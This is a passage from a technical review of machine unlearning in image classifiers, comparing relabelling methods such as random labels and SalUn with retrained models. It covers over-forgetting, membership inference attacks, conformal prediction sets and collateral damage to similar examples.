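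With fixed wrong labels, longer training eventually raises the membership rate again, as it did in the full-class rocket test. Entropy follows an inverted U over such a run, according to He and colleagues. After 20 epochs on TinyImageNet with 10% of the data deleted, the attack classified 44.08% of Amnesiac's forget images as members, close to the retrained model's 46.75% and much closer than NatMU's 28.12%. But Amnesiac's forget accuracy was 0.00%, compared with 66.00% for the retrained model. A method can therefore match the retrained model's membership rate and still over-forget severely. Bad Teacher's membership rate stayed at zero in the same test because its near-uniform targets keep entropy high however long training lasts.

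### The distribution of true-class probabilities

Entropy does not depend on which label is correct, so the membership rates are only indirect evidence about the true-class probability. Yu and colleagues deleted a random 20% of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet18 and plotted the distribution of the probability itself over the forget images, for both SalUn and the retrained model. SalUn's probabilities were lower, and they were also lower in further plots for randomly chosen forget sets in other settings.

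The problem was much less visible in accuracy. When Yu and colleagues deleted 30% of CIFAR-100 evenly across classes, SalUn's forget accuracy was 56.93%, about two points below the retrained model's 59.11%. The two models' membership scores were also similar, at 44.06 for SalUn and 40.89 for the retrained model. In the paper's tables, that score is close to 100 minus forget accuracy, so it probably wouldn't reveal a confidence collapse that an entropy-based attack detects.

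The plots are the most direct evidence that relabelling lowers the true-class probability as well as overall confidence. However, they compare whole distributions and do not pair each image's probability under SalUn with its probability under the retrained model, so they do not show how many images meet Yu and colleagues' per-example definition of over-forgetting.

### How low confidence can reveal deletions

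A person who asks a company to delete their photograph may also want to hide that it was in the training set. The model's unusually low confidence on that photograph can reveal that it was, a form of the Streisand effect. Because Amnesiac, Bad Teacher and SalUn have very low membership rates, He and colleagues raise this concern about them.

The CIFAR-100 figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose an attacker has equal numbers of deleted images and images that the company never used, and guesses "deleted" whenever the entropy classifier labels an image "non-member". Against Amnesiac, this rule is right for 92.68% of the deleted images. Amnesiac and the retrained model have nearly identical test accuracy, so their outputs on unseen images are plausibly similar too. If they are, the rule is right for about 55% of the unseen images, and the attacker's overall accuracy is about 74%.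 Against the retrained model, the same rule would be right half the time.

The clue is much weaker when deletions are rare. If the attacker checks 500 deleted images mixed with 10,000 unseen ones, the rule flags about 463 deleted images and 4,476 unseen ones, so only about 9% of the flags are correct. The model is also uncertain about many ordinary images because they are hard to classify. An attacker could set a stricter cut-off, but we can't tell from He and colleagues' figures how well that would work.

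An attacker can learn more by comparing the model before and after unlearning. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes an attack that queries both models with the same example, combines their output probabilities, and uses a classifier to infer whether the example was in the original training set. Retraining can also expose an example to this attack. In the ten-class example, it lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.99 to 0.75. Relabelling that lowers it to 0.28 causes a much larger change, while the probabilities for an unrelated image may hardly change. Over-forgetting can therefore make it easier than retraining does to infer that an example was in the training set.

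### What a stronger attack would have to show

He and colleagues concede that their attack "cannot precisely infer membership" and use it as an additional way to compare unlearned and retrained models. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* describes the basic attacks typical of unlearning papers as far from the state of the art in privacy and security research.

The attack gives very different results for Amnesiac and the retrained model because the two models differ in how confident they are. A crude attack can easily miss a leak, but that does not explain the different results. The size of the difference in confidence is less certain, because the attack turns entropy into a yes-or-no answer. If many images lie near the dividing line, a small rise in entropy can change many answers.

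The attack also ignores the difficulty of each image. Suppose an unlearned model gives the true class a probability of 0.28 on two images. Models that never trained on the first image give it about 0.75, and models that never trained on the second give it about 0.30. Only the first image's prediction is suspicious. Its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have fallen from 1.10 to −0.94. If the log-odds of retrained models have a standard deviation of 0.5, that is a drop of about four standard deviations. The second image's log-odds have fallen only from −0.85 to −0.94, well within normal variation. If the remaining probability is spread over the other classes in the same way for both images, the entropy attack gives the same result for both.

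A per-example attack makes this comparison separately for each image. U-LiRA, an adaptation of the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to unlearning, trains many "shadow" models on different subsets of the data. For each image $x_i$, some of these models train on it and then unlearn it, and others never train on it. The attacker records a score $s_i$, such as the log-odds of the true class, and asks which group the model under attack more closely resembles:

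$$\Lambda_i = \frac{p(s_i \mid \text{the model unlearned } x_i)}{p(s_i \mid \text{the model never trained on } x_i)}$$

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the model unlearned the image. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) describes the result as a measure of how easily an attacker can distinguish an unlearned model's predictions from those of retrained models. The method takes a lot of computation. For each image, *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* used 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 for which it was a held-out test image. U-LiRA generally outperformed a simpler attack that used one classifier for all images, even though the simpler attack had the advantage of training its classifier on outputs from the model under attack.

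To confirm a confidence collapse, researchers would need to show, example by example, that the unlearned models give particular images lower scores than models that never trained on them, by more than the normal variation between training runs. A high attack success rate would not be enough, since U-LiRA can also succeed because the unlearned model is still *too* confident about the deleted images, which would be under-forgetting. Researchers therefore need to report the direction of the difference along with the success rate.

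The shadow models also need to be tuned as carefully as the model under attack, because a relabelled model's confidence depends strongly on the learning rate. Cadet and colleagues ran 200 trials in each hyperparameter search for this purpose. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) defends attacks that need less compute because they generally rank unlearning methods in the same order as U-LiRA, but a shared ranking does not establish the size or direction of a gap.

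*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that researchers who use an attack to evaluate unlearning hope for a low success rate on deleted examples, while someone trying to expose private data wants a high one. A membership rate near zero may look like excellent forgetting to an evaluator, but it can be as useful as a rate near 100% to an attacker who is looking for deleted images rather than current training members.

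### Whether the correct label remains plausible

When a model misclassifies a forget image, the correct label may still be its second choice. Shi and colleagues tested for this with conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible labels. They set aside 2,000 images that the model had not trained on and computed $1-p_y$ for the correct label $y$ of each one. They then chose a threshold $\hat{q}$ such that 95% of these values were below it. For any other image $x$, the set of plausible labels is

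$$C(x) = \{\,j : 1-p_j(x) < \hat{q}\,\}$$

For example, if $\hat{q}$ is 0.9, the set contains every label with a probability above 0.1. If an unlearned model assigns a picture of a cat a probability of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", it misclassifies the picture, but "cat" is still in the set.

These are the results for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Deleted | Model | Misclassified forget images | Correct label still in the set |
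|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrained | 431 | 132 (30.6%) |
| 10% | Fine-tuning on the retain set | 192 | 112 (58.3%) |
| 10% | Random labels | 380 | 173 (45.5%) |
| 50% | Retrained | 2,745 | 1,573 (57.3%) |
| 50% | Fine-tuning on the retain set | 647 | 431 (66.6%) |
| 50% | Random labels | 2,625 | 1,795 (68.4%) |

Shi and colleagues call it "fake forgetting" when a model misclassifies an image but keeps the correct label in its prediction set. They stress that they do not apply the term to the retrained model, whose percentages result mostly from the 95% threshold. If forget images behave like the images used to set the threshold, about 5% of them should have the correct label outside the prediction set. The retrained model misclassified 10.98% of the forget set in the 50% case, so the correct label should remain in the prediction set for roughly $(10.98-5)/10.98$, or 54%, of its errors. The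 actual figure was 57.3%. The informative comparison is with random labels, which exceeded the retrained model by 14.9 points in the 10% case and 11.1 points in the 50% case.

A low forget accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the information. It means that the model scores another label above the correct one, but the correct label may be only slightly behind. This is likely when relabelling has only just changed the model's prediction for an image.

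The result is also compatible with over-forgetting, because a model that spreads its probability widely can have many labels in the set. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Shi and colleagues deleted 10% of the data from a vision transformer. The random-label model misclassified 26.9% of the forget images, compared with 14.7% for the retrained model, so it over-forgot as measured by accuracy. But its sets contained the correct label for 96.9% of the forget images, compared with 94.4% for the retrained model. Its average set had 17.89 labels, compared with 1.88 for the retrained model, so the inclusion of the correct label is much weaker evidence of what the model knows.

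*Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, applied the procedure to a membership attack, which classes each image as "member" or "non-member". With 10% of CIFAR-10 deleted, the attack classed 654 forget images as non-members for the retrained model and 1,289 for the random-label model. "Member" remained a plausible answer for 32.0% of the retrained model's non-members and 78.4% of the random-label model's. Many of the additional non-member answers were evidently borderline, which supports the concern that a yes-or-no attack can exaggerate a change in confidence. That concern applies less to results like Amnesiac's on the sea images, where the rate fell almost to zero.

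Conformal prediction's 95% guarantee requires the forget images to be statistically interchangeable with the images that set the threshold, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold after unlearning. The absence of the true label from the prediction set also does not prove that the model has forgotten the image. A network that has memorised "lorry" as the label for a picture of a cat will leave "cat" out of the set because it recognises that picture.

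For this reason, the set also needs to be compared with the retrained model's. Shi and colleagues use a conformal ratio, which divides the share of images whose set contains the correct label by the average size of the set. They propose judging the ratio by how close it is to the retrained model's when the aim is privacy, and by how low it is when the aim is to remove biased or incorrect information. On Tiny ImageNet, the random-label model had a ratio of 0.054, the lowest of the 12 methods they tested, while the retrained model's was 0.503. That is the best score for removing bias, but it is 0.449 below the target for privacy.

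## How the error spreads to similar examples

Training a network on a wrong label for one image changes weights that it also uses for other images. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) suggested in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* that forcing a wrong class on a deleted image will also pull a retained image towards that class if the two are close neighbours in the network's representation. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich prove a version of this for linear models and test it in deep networks by comparing the unlearned and retrained models example by example.

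The effect is called localized collateral forgetting. If a model retrained without half of its couch pictures mistakes a new couch for a bed, the same mistake by the unlearned model does not count as localized collateral forgetting.

### How a change in one logit reaches another

Proposition 3.2 concerns logistic regression in which the developer trains only on the forget examples, with labels redrawn from both classes at every step. An example with features $x$ has the logit $\langle\theta, x\rangle$. With one forget example $x_f$ and no weight decay, each step adds some multiple $a$ of $x_f$ to the weights. This changes the forget example's own logit by $a\langle x_f, x_f\rangle$ and the logit of another example $x_q$ by $a\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$. The ratio is the same at every step, so over the whole run

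$$\Delta z_q = \frac{\langle x_q, x_f\rangle}{\langle x_f, x_f\rangle}\,\Delta z_f$$

If all feature vectors have length 1, the ratio is the cosine similarity of the two examples. Suppose training pushes the forget example's logit from 4 to 0. The logit of an example with a similarity of 0.8 then falls by 3.2, and the logit of one with a similarity of 0.1 falls by 0.4. If both started at a logit of 4, the true-class probability falls from 0.98 to 0.69 for the first example and from 0.98 to 0.97 for the second.

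Any change in a retained example's logit is an error, because the proposition assumes that the original and retrained models both fit the retained targets exactly and so give the example the same logit. The neighbour's logit therefore becomes wrong even if the forget example's logit ends up correct. For example, if the retrained model's logit for the forget example is 3, a run that lowers it from 4 to exactly 3 still lowers the neighbour's logit by 0.8. A better label reduces this error, but removing it requires training on the retained examples as well.

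With several forget examples and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the full result is

$$\langle\theta_T, x_q\rangle - \langle\theta_*, x_q\rangle = (\Gamma-1)\,z_0^{(q)} + \alpha_q^\top\big(z_T^{(F)} - \Gamma z_0^{(F)}\big), \qquad \alpha_q = (X_F X_F^\top)^{-1}X_F x_q$$

Here $\theta_T$ and $\theta_*$ are the unlearned and retrained weights, the rows of $X_F$ are the forget examples' features, and $z_0$ and $z_T$ are the logits before and after unlearning. $\Gamma$ is the factor by which weight decay alone shrinks the weights over the run. The coefficients $\alpha_q$ describe the projection of $x_q$ onto the span of the forget examples and replace the single similarity used in the simple case.

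Small similarities can add up to a large change. Suppose 25 forget examples are at right angles to one another and each has a similarity of 0.1 to $x_q$. If all their logits fall by 4, the logit of $x_q$ falls by 10. If about half of them rise by 4 instead, the changes nearly cancel. A forget set drawn from one class is more likely to shift its neighbours' logits in the same direction than a random mixture of classes. The same coefficients also pass on noise from the random draws, so the logits of close neighbours vary more from run to run.

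Gradient ascent behaves similarly. Proposition 3.1 covers linear regression with one deleted example. It shows that a retained example's expected squared error exceeds the retrained model's by

$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2\, c\,\sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. In this expression, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c$ depends on the deleted example and the length of the run, but not on $x_q$. Because the similarity is squared, the excess at 0.8 is 64 times the excess at 0.1.

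With random labels and weight decay, by contrast, the expected logit eventually goes to zero on every example, including those that have nothing in common with the forget set. The final error is then the negative of the retrained logit, so a retained example with a retrained logit of 4 ends up 4 too low, however similar it is to the forget set. Weight decay causes this part of the damage, since without it an example orthogonal to the whole forget set keeps its logit.

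Practical runs stop long before that. In Dolgova and Stich's MNIST experiment, weight decay shrinks the weights by less than two parts in a hundred million over 300 steps at their learning rate. In such a short run, only the projection onto the forget examples matters.

### What the retain set can repair

Amnesiac and SalUn also train on the retain set. Proposition 3.3 describes the outcome when the developer uses all of it, trains to convergence and lets the weight decay become vanishingly small. The unlearned model then agrees with the retrained one on every retained example, but it can still be wrong on new ones. If a new example is the combination $x_q = X_R^\top v_R + X_F^\top v_F$ of retained and forgotten features, its logit is

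$$\langle\theta_*, x_q\rangle - \langle\theta_*, X_F^\top v_F\rangle$$

The second term is the part of the retrained model's logit that comes from the forget examples' features. Random labels set the logits on the forget examples to zero, so this part is lost.

The earlier two-weight example shows the effect if its outputs are read as logits and the retained example has a logit of 4. The retained features are (1, 0) and the forget features are (0.6, 0.8). Retraining gives the weights (4, 0) and a forget logit of 2.4. Random labels with full retain training give the weights (4, −3), which keep the retained logit at 4 but lower the forget logit to zero.

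| Example | Similarity to the forget example | Retrained logit | Logit after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained, (1, 0) | 0.60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| New, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| New, (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

The second row shows the case that Dolgova and Stich emphasise, in which a new example close to the deleted one loses more than half its logit. The example in the third row has no similarity to the deleted one, yet its error is just as large, in the other direction. Once training includes retain examples, the error depends on the part of an example that the retain set cannot reproduce, and cosine similarity to the forget set is only a rough guide to that part.

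### Deleting part of a class

In a simple test, Dolgova and Stich deleted the digit 9 from MNIST by training on the nines alone with random labels. Over ten repeats, the digits whose representations were closest to the nines' lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. This is close to the setting of Proposition 3.2, with no retain examples to repair the damage, so a clear effect is expected. The trend is also based on only nine digits.

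The tests on CIFAR-100 are more realistic. Dolgova and Stich used each relabelling method for 20 epochs to make a ResNet-56 forget half of its 500 "couch" images, then measured accuracy on the 250 that remained in the training data. The retrained model got 99.7% of them right (about one error), compared with 88.2% for random labels (about 30 errors) and 81.2% for SalUn (about 47). Random labels reduced accuracy on the retained couch images even though the method under-forgot the deleted ones.

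Wrong labels cause only part of this loss. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set also lowered accuracy on the retained couches, to 95.2%. Random labels lowered accuracy on the whole retain set from 99.9% to 94.6%. The table gives these comparisons for all six classes that Dolgova and Stich tested, each with half its images deleted. All figures are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Class | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Random labels | SalUn | Random labels, whole retain set |
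|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 99.7 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 81.2 | 94.6 |
| Oak tree | 98.9 | 90.0 | 70.7 | 76.6 | 94.2 |
| Apple | 99.7 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 89.9 | 94.1 |
| Hamster | 100.0 | 91.9 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 94.6 |
| Road | 100.0 | 97.6 | 94.5 | 87.9 | 94.6 |
| Shark | 99.7 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 80.3 | 94.0 |

For every class, random labels gave lower accuracy on the retained images than fine-tuning did, by between 0.9 points (apples) and 19.3 points (oak trees). The oak-tree runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points. For apples and roads, random labels did no more damage within the class than across the retain set. The retrained model also recognises these two classes best in test images, at 82% and 88%. Perhaps the remaining images of a distinctive class are enough to keep it recognisable despite the wrong labels.

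The size of the damage also depends on how Dolgova and Stich chose settings. They took the setting with the lowest forget accuracy among those that kept accuracy above 70% on the retained images of the class and above 90% on the whole retain set. This rule avoids using the retrained model, but it allows a lot of damage to the rest of the class in exchange for more forgetting. A more cautious developer would probably see smaller losses.

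Their results on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, are harder to explain another way. They trained a small vision transformer and deleted 90% of the nines. After unlearning with random labels, the model still classified 99.6% of the retain set correctly, so there was almost no general loss of accuracy. But its accuracy on the retained nines was 36.3%, compared with 100% for the retrained model. Its accuracy on the deleted nines was 36.0%, so it barely distinguished the nines it was supposed to keep from the ones it was supposed to forget. SalUn scored 30.7% on the retained nines. When only half of the nines were deleted, accuracy on the retained nines was much higher, at 92.5% for random labels and 88.2% for SalUn.

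Compared with retraining, random labels lowered accuracy on new images of the affected class in one test but not in another. In the 90% SVHN test, accuracy on unseen nines was 23.8% with random labels and 48.9% after retraining. On unseen couches, random labels scored 50.2% and the retrained model 49.6%. Under Proposition 3.3, we would expect the reverse for couches, with accuracy recovering on the retained images but not on new ones. However, the proposition describes training that runs to convergence, and these runs stopped before accuracy on the retained couches had recovered. The match on unseen couches may also be two errors cancelling out. Fine-tuning scored 58.6% on them, presumably because the model still benefited from the deleted couches, and random labels may have removed that benefit and done damage of similar size elsewhere.

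### How the deviation grows with similarity

Class labels are a crude measure of closeness, so Dolgova and Stich also sorted individual images by similarity. They computed the cosine similarity between each image's representation in the original model and the average representation of the forget set. They then grouped the images into bins and calculated two gaps for each bin $B$. One is the drop in accuracy relative to retraining. The other is the average drop in true-class probability,

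$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\big[p_{\theta_*}(y\mid x) - p_{\theta_u}(y\mid x)\big]$$

When half of the couches were deleted, both gaps were much larger in the high-similarity bins than in the others, for retained and test images. Both gaps grew further when 90% of the couches were deleted. The affected neighbourhood extends beyond couches, since about 1,000 retained images had a similarity above roughly 0.75 and at most 250 of them can have been couches.

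A developer can roughly identify the affected neighbours without a retrained model. Dolgova and Stich took a copy of the original model, applied a single step of gradient ascent on the forget set, and measured how much accuracy each bin lost. The images most similar to the forget set again lost the most. They use these results to choose the neighbours for their remedy, which trains a small teacher model to supply better labels.

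Two other studies find that relabelling does more harm when the forget set resembles the remaining data. Zhao and colleagues made three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images that were increasingly entangled with the retain set, meaning harder to separate from it in the original model's representation. To score each method, they calculated how far its accuracy differed from the retrained model's on the forget, retain and test sets, subtracted each difference from 1 and multiplied the three results. A score of 1 means that all three accuracies match the retrained model's.

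| Model | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

The score for random labels fell by 0.324 between the low and high sets, while the score for fine-tuning fell by only 0.044. The score also includes errors on the forget set, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from errors on retained neighbours.

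Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, measured accuracy on similar examples separately. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 and then unlearned the aquarium fish. After unlearning with SalUn, the model correctly classified 52.27% of the retained fish in the training set and 86.35% of the training images from the other broad classes. Before unlearning, it had classified all of them correctly. On test images, the figures were 34.90% and 71.78%, down from 80.00% and 85.33%. Cheng and colleagues compare with the original model rather than a retrained one, but this matters little for the training images, because a retrained model should also fit nearly all of them. They also aimed for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, which favours aggressive settings.

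They found the same pattern in text. They deliberately mislabelled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, trained a classifier to separate toxic sentences from normal ones, and then used SalUn to unlearn the mislabelled sentences. The model's accuracy on harmless training sentences about LGBTQ people fell from 97.77% to 60.80%, meaning it flagged about 39% of them as toxic. On the other retained sentences, accuracy fell only from 92.33% to 85.30%.

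Similarity to the forget set does not always make an example more vulnerable. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses no wrong labels. It resets the 30% of a network's weights most important to the forget set, then fine-tunes them on the retain set. The researchers deleted 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images and found the most similar retained image of the same class for each. Accuracy on these neighbours ended 0.31 points below the retrained model's, compared with 0.49 points below for the retain set as a whole. The researchers' explanation is that close neighbours tend to lie in crowded regions, where the network can easily relearn them from similar images, while unusual images are harder to recover. The differences are tiny, but they fit the view that neighbours suffer mainly when the method trains the network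 to give wrong answers for similar images.

The study also offers a possible reason why SalUn usually did worse than plain random labels on the retained images in the CIFAR-100 class tests. Weights that matter to the forget set can matter just as much to similar retained examples, so a mask chosen from the forget set alone concentrates the updates on weights that both groups share. But the two methods used separately tuned learning rates in those tests, so the mask may not be the cause.

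### Measuring damage against the original model

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, propose a measure of damage near the forget set that needs neither retained data nor a retrained model. It applies to the deletion of whole classes. They start from the forget images and alter each one slightly, with a change of at most $\varepsilon = 0.03$ per pixel value, chosen to raise the original model's loss. This moves the images towards the boundary with other classes. The score, OU@$\varepsilon$, is the average difference between two predictions on these altered images $x'$:

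$$\mathrm{OU@}\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[D\big(\tilde p_{\theta_o}(x')\,\|\,p_{\theta_u}(x')\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The baseline $\tilde p_{\theta_o}$ is the original model's prediction with the forgotten classes set to zero and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. If the original model gives an altered cat picture 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "deer", the baseline after deleting cats is 0.75 for "dog" and 0.25 for "deer". A low score means the unlearned model divides probability among the other classes much as the original did.

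A model retrained without cats might not have those preferences. Ha and colleagues deleted one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and evaluated the retrained model alongside the others. They also measured accuracy on the 2% of retained test images whose representations were closest to the deleted class.

| Model | OU@$\varepsilon$ | Accuracy on all retained test images (%) | Accuracy on the closest 2% (%) |
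|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 93.98 | 57.78 |
| Retrained | 0.2384 | 94.71 | 81.11 |
| Random labels | 0.1561 | 91.41 | 61.67 |
| SalUn | 0.1664 | 89.09 | 63.89 |

Measured by OU@$\varepsilon$, retraining does more damage near the forget set than random labels do, but the retrained model is almost 20 points more accurate on the closest images. Its accuracy there is 23.33 points higher than the original model's, probably because the original confuses many of these images with the deleted class, and a model that never learned that class cannot make this mistake. Random labels also remove the class as a possible answer, but they raise accuracy by only 3.89 points.

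Ha and colleagues acknowledge the difference and write that, for their purposes, the retrained model is "not the normative reference". They want the model to stop recognising a class or a person while keeping the rest of the original's knowledge, which is a reasonable aim for a face-recognition system. But OU@$\varepsilon$ would rank random labels above retraining, so it would be misleading for a company that has to show that its model behaves as if it had never used the data.

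## What benchmarks show about the size and direction of the gap

Unlearning with random labels does not always cause over-forgetting. In this section, the gap is the unlearned model's forget accuracy minus the retrained model's, so a negative gap means over-forgetting and a positive gap means under-forgetting. In tests by Yu and colleagues and by Dolgova and Stich, random labels produced gaps from −34 to +29 points.

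### The same method on both sides of the retrained model

Yu and colleagues tested random labels on three datasets. With VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the method over-forgot on Tiny-ImageNet, where forget accuracy was 18.50%, below the retrained model's 25.63%. It under-forgot on CIFAR-10, where forget accuracy was 72.37%, above the retrained model's 65.94%. The caption of their main table swaps the settings of these two experiments, but the column headings and the appendix agree with each other, so the figures here follow the headings.

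The exponent $\gamma$ in the table describes how unevenly the deletions are spread across classes. The number of images deleted from the class of rank $k$ is proportional to $1/k^\gamma$, so $\gamma = 0$ means an even spread. The CIFAR-100 runs used a ResNet18.

| Dataset | Deleted | Exponent $\gamma$ | Retrained (%) | Random labels (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 1/2 | 65.94 | 72.37 | +6.43 |
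| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 1/4 | 64.82 | 31.07 | −33.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 1/4 | 62.09 | 47.49 | −14.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 1/4 | 57.13 | 44.24 | −12.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 1/4 | 53.01 | 33.86 | −19.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 1/4 | 48.44 | 67.78 | +19.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 1 | 25.63 | 18.50 | −7.13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20% | 0 | 48.87 | 32.47 | −16.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 30% | 1/3 | 44.57 | 31.76 | −12.81 |

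Over-forgetting is the more common result here, but some of the gap sizes may be wrong. In most of the random-label results, forget accuracy and the membership score add up to exactly 100. For CIFAR-100 with 10%, 20% and 30% deleted, they add up to exactly 80, 90 and 110, which looks like a mistyped digit in one of the two columns. If the errors are in the accuracies, the three gaps become −13.75, −4.60 and −22.89. The method over-forgets either way, but the largest gap in the table, −33.75, may be overstated by 20 points.

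The labels alone cannot explain gaps of this size. SalUn uses the same random labels as this baseline but freezes half of the weights, and its gap stayed between −2.38 and +0.98 points in the CIFAR-100 runs with 10% to 40% of the data deleted. Habbati and colleagues' test suggested that the choice of weights hardly affects where training ends, so the training settings are a more likely cause. Yu and colleagues trained the baselines for 10 to 20 epochs and searched learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.02, but they do not explain how they chose among the results. On CIFAR-10, even plain fine-tuning on the retain set forgot more than random labels did, and its result of 68.42% was also closer to the retrained model's.

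### Larger deletions

More wrong labels do not always cause more over-forgetting. On CIFAR-100, the gap changed from −19.15 points (over-forgetting) with 40% deleted to +19.34 (under-forgetting) with 50% deleted. Fan and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 changed sign in the same way, though by much less. Their random-label baseline over-forgot by 2.37 points with 10% deleted and under-forgot by 3.11 points with 50% deleted.

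A limit on how much a network can memorise would produce this pattern. Half of CIFAR-100 is 25,000 images, and a short run may not be long enough to fit that many arbitrary labels while keeping the true labels of the other half. The random-label model did not fit all the retained data in that run. Its retain accuracy was 96.30%, compared with 99.94% for the retrained model.

But a limit of this kind should take effect gradually, and a swing of 38 points between neighbouring deletion sizes looks more like the result of a change in learning rate. With half of the data deleted, the method still over-forgot on Tiny-ImageNet (32.16% compared with 40.60%), but it came within a point of the retrained model in Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. The size of the deletion therefore does not determine whether the method forgets too much or too little.

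### Frequent and rare classes

The spread of deletions across classes has a clearer effect. Yu and colleagues deleted 30% of CIFAR-100 at seven levels of imbalance and ran SalUn on each. The last column is the average gap over four metrics.

| Exponent $\gamma$ | Retrained (%) | SalUn (%) | Gap (points) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.11 | 56.93 | −2.18 | 1.55 |
| 1/4 | 57.13 | 55.19 | −1.94 | 1.54 |
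| 1/3 | 56.29 | 54.00 | −2.29 | 1.54 |
| 1/2 | 50.36 | 48.47 | −1.89 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 19.30 | 21.75 | +2.45 | 2.04 |
| 3/2 | 4.43 | 5.75 | +1.32 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 4.79 | +2.97 | 2.29 |

SalUn over-forgets in the four most even cases and under-forgets in the three most uneven ones. Any one of these gaps could be noise, since they are only about two points and the table gives no standard deviations. But a single switch from over-forgetting to under-forgetting as the cases become more uneven is harder to explain by chance.

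The sign probably changes because several classes lost all or nearly all of their images. If the deletions followed the $1/k$ rule exactly, about 2,900 of the 15,000 deleted images would come from the first class, but a CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so the researchers must have capped the counts. The retrained model's accuracy on the deleted images from those classes would then be close to zero, as in full-class deletion, so an unlearned model could only match it or under-forget.

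By contrast, when a class loses only a few images, the retrained model still learns the class from the remaining ones and recognises most of the deleted images, which leaves plenty of room to over-forget. Random-label training pushes every forget image away from its correct label with the same loss and learning rate, however many images of the class remain.

This matches what Yu and colleagues observed. They divided the classes into three groups by the number of images deleted from each. As the imbalance grew, SalUn went from over-forgetting the classes with the most deletions to under-forgetting them, and it over-forgot the classes with the fewest deletions more severely. Yu and colleagues call the error on the rarer classes under-forgetting in one sentence, but over-forgetting in the formal statement of the result and in the appendix.

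The FaLW paper shows SalUn's errors for each group only in plots. It gives numbers for its own method, FaLW, which adjusts the loss on each forget image to reduce these errors. With an exponent of 3/2, FaLW's overall gap was +0.20 points, made up of +0.69 for the most deleted classes, −8.04 for the middle group and −9.46 for the least deleted. These figures are consistent only if the first group contains about 95% of the forget set. The overall gap therefore barely reflects the error of more than nine points on the least deleted classes, which remains even though FaLW was designed to correct it.

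Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a forget set has 400 images from heavily deleted classes and 100 from lightly deleted classes. The retrained model gets 10% of the first group and 70% of the second right, while an unlearned model gets 20% and 30% right. Both models classify 110 of the 500 images correctly, so the overall gap is zero, although the unlearned model's accuracy is 10 points too high on the heavily deleted classes and 40 points too low on the lightly deleted ones.

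### Deleting part of one class

Dolgova and Stich deleted half or 90% of a single class. Judged by accuracy, random labels under-forgot in eight of their nine tests, but a membership attack suggested over-forgetting. They define the membership score as the share of deleted images that the attack classifies as non-members, so a score above the retrained model's suggests too much forgetting. The CIFAR-100 tests used a ResNet-56, and the SVHN tests used a small vision transformer. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

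| Deleted | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: random labels | Classed as non-members: retrained | Classed as non-members: random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the couches | 47.4 | 73.2 | 71.3 | 84.9 |
| Half of the oak trees | 61.1 | 71.5 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Half of the apples | 79.3 | 88.4 | 35.7 | 94.4 |
| Half of the hamsters | 72.7 | 81.3 | 47.3 | 96.4 |
| Half of the roads | 86.1 | 91.4 | 26.3 | 85.7 |
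| Half of the sharks | 54.9 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| 90% of the couches | 17.2 | 46.4 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| SVHN, half of the nines | 74.9 | 90.3 | 29.9 | 99.9 |
| SVHN, 90% of the nines | 51.1 | 36.0 | 56.2 | 100.0 |

Some rows are less reliable than others. The couch membership score had a standard deviation of 13.6 points over the five runs, as large as its difference from the retrained model's score. The forget accuracy for oak trees varied by 27.9 points. But the membership score is higher for random labels than for the retrained model in all nine rows, and the difference is more than 40 points for apples, hamsters, roads and both SVHN tests.

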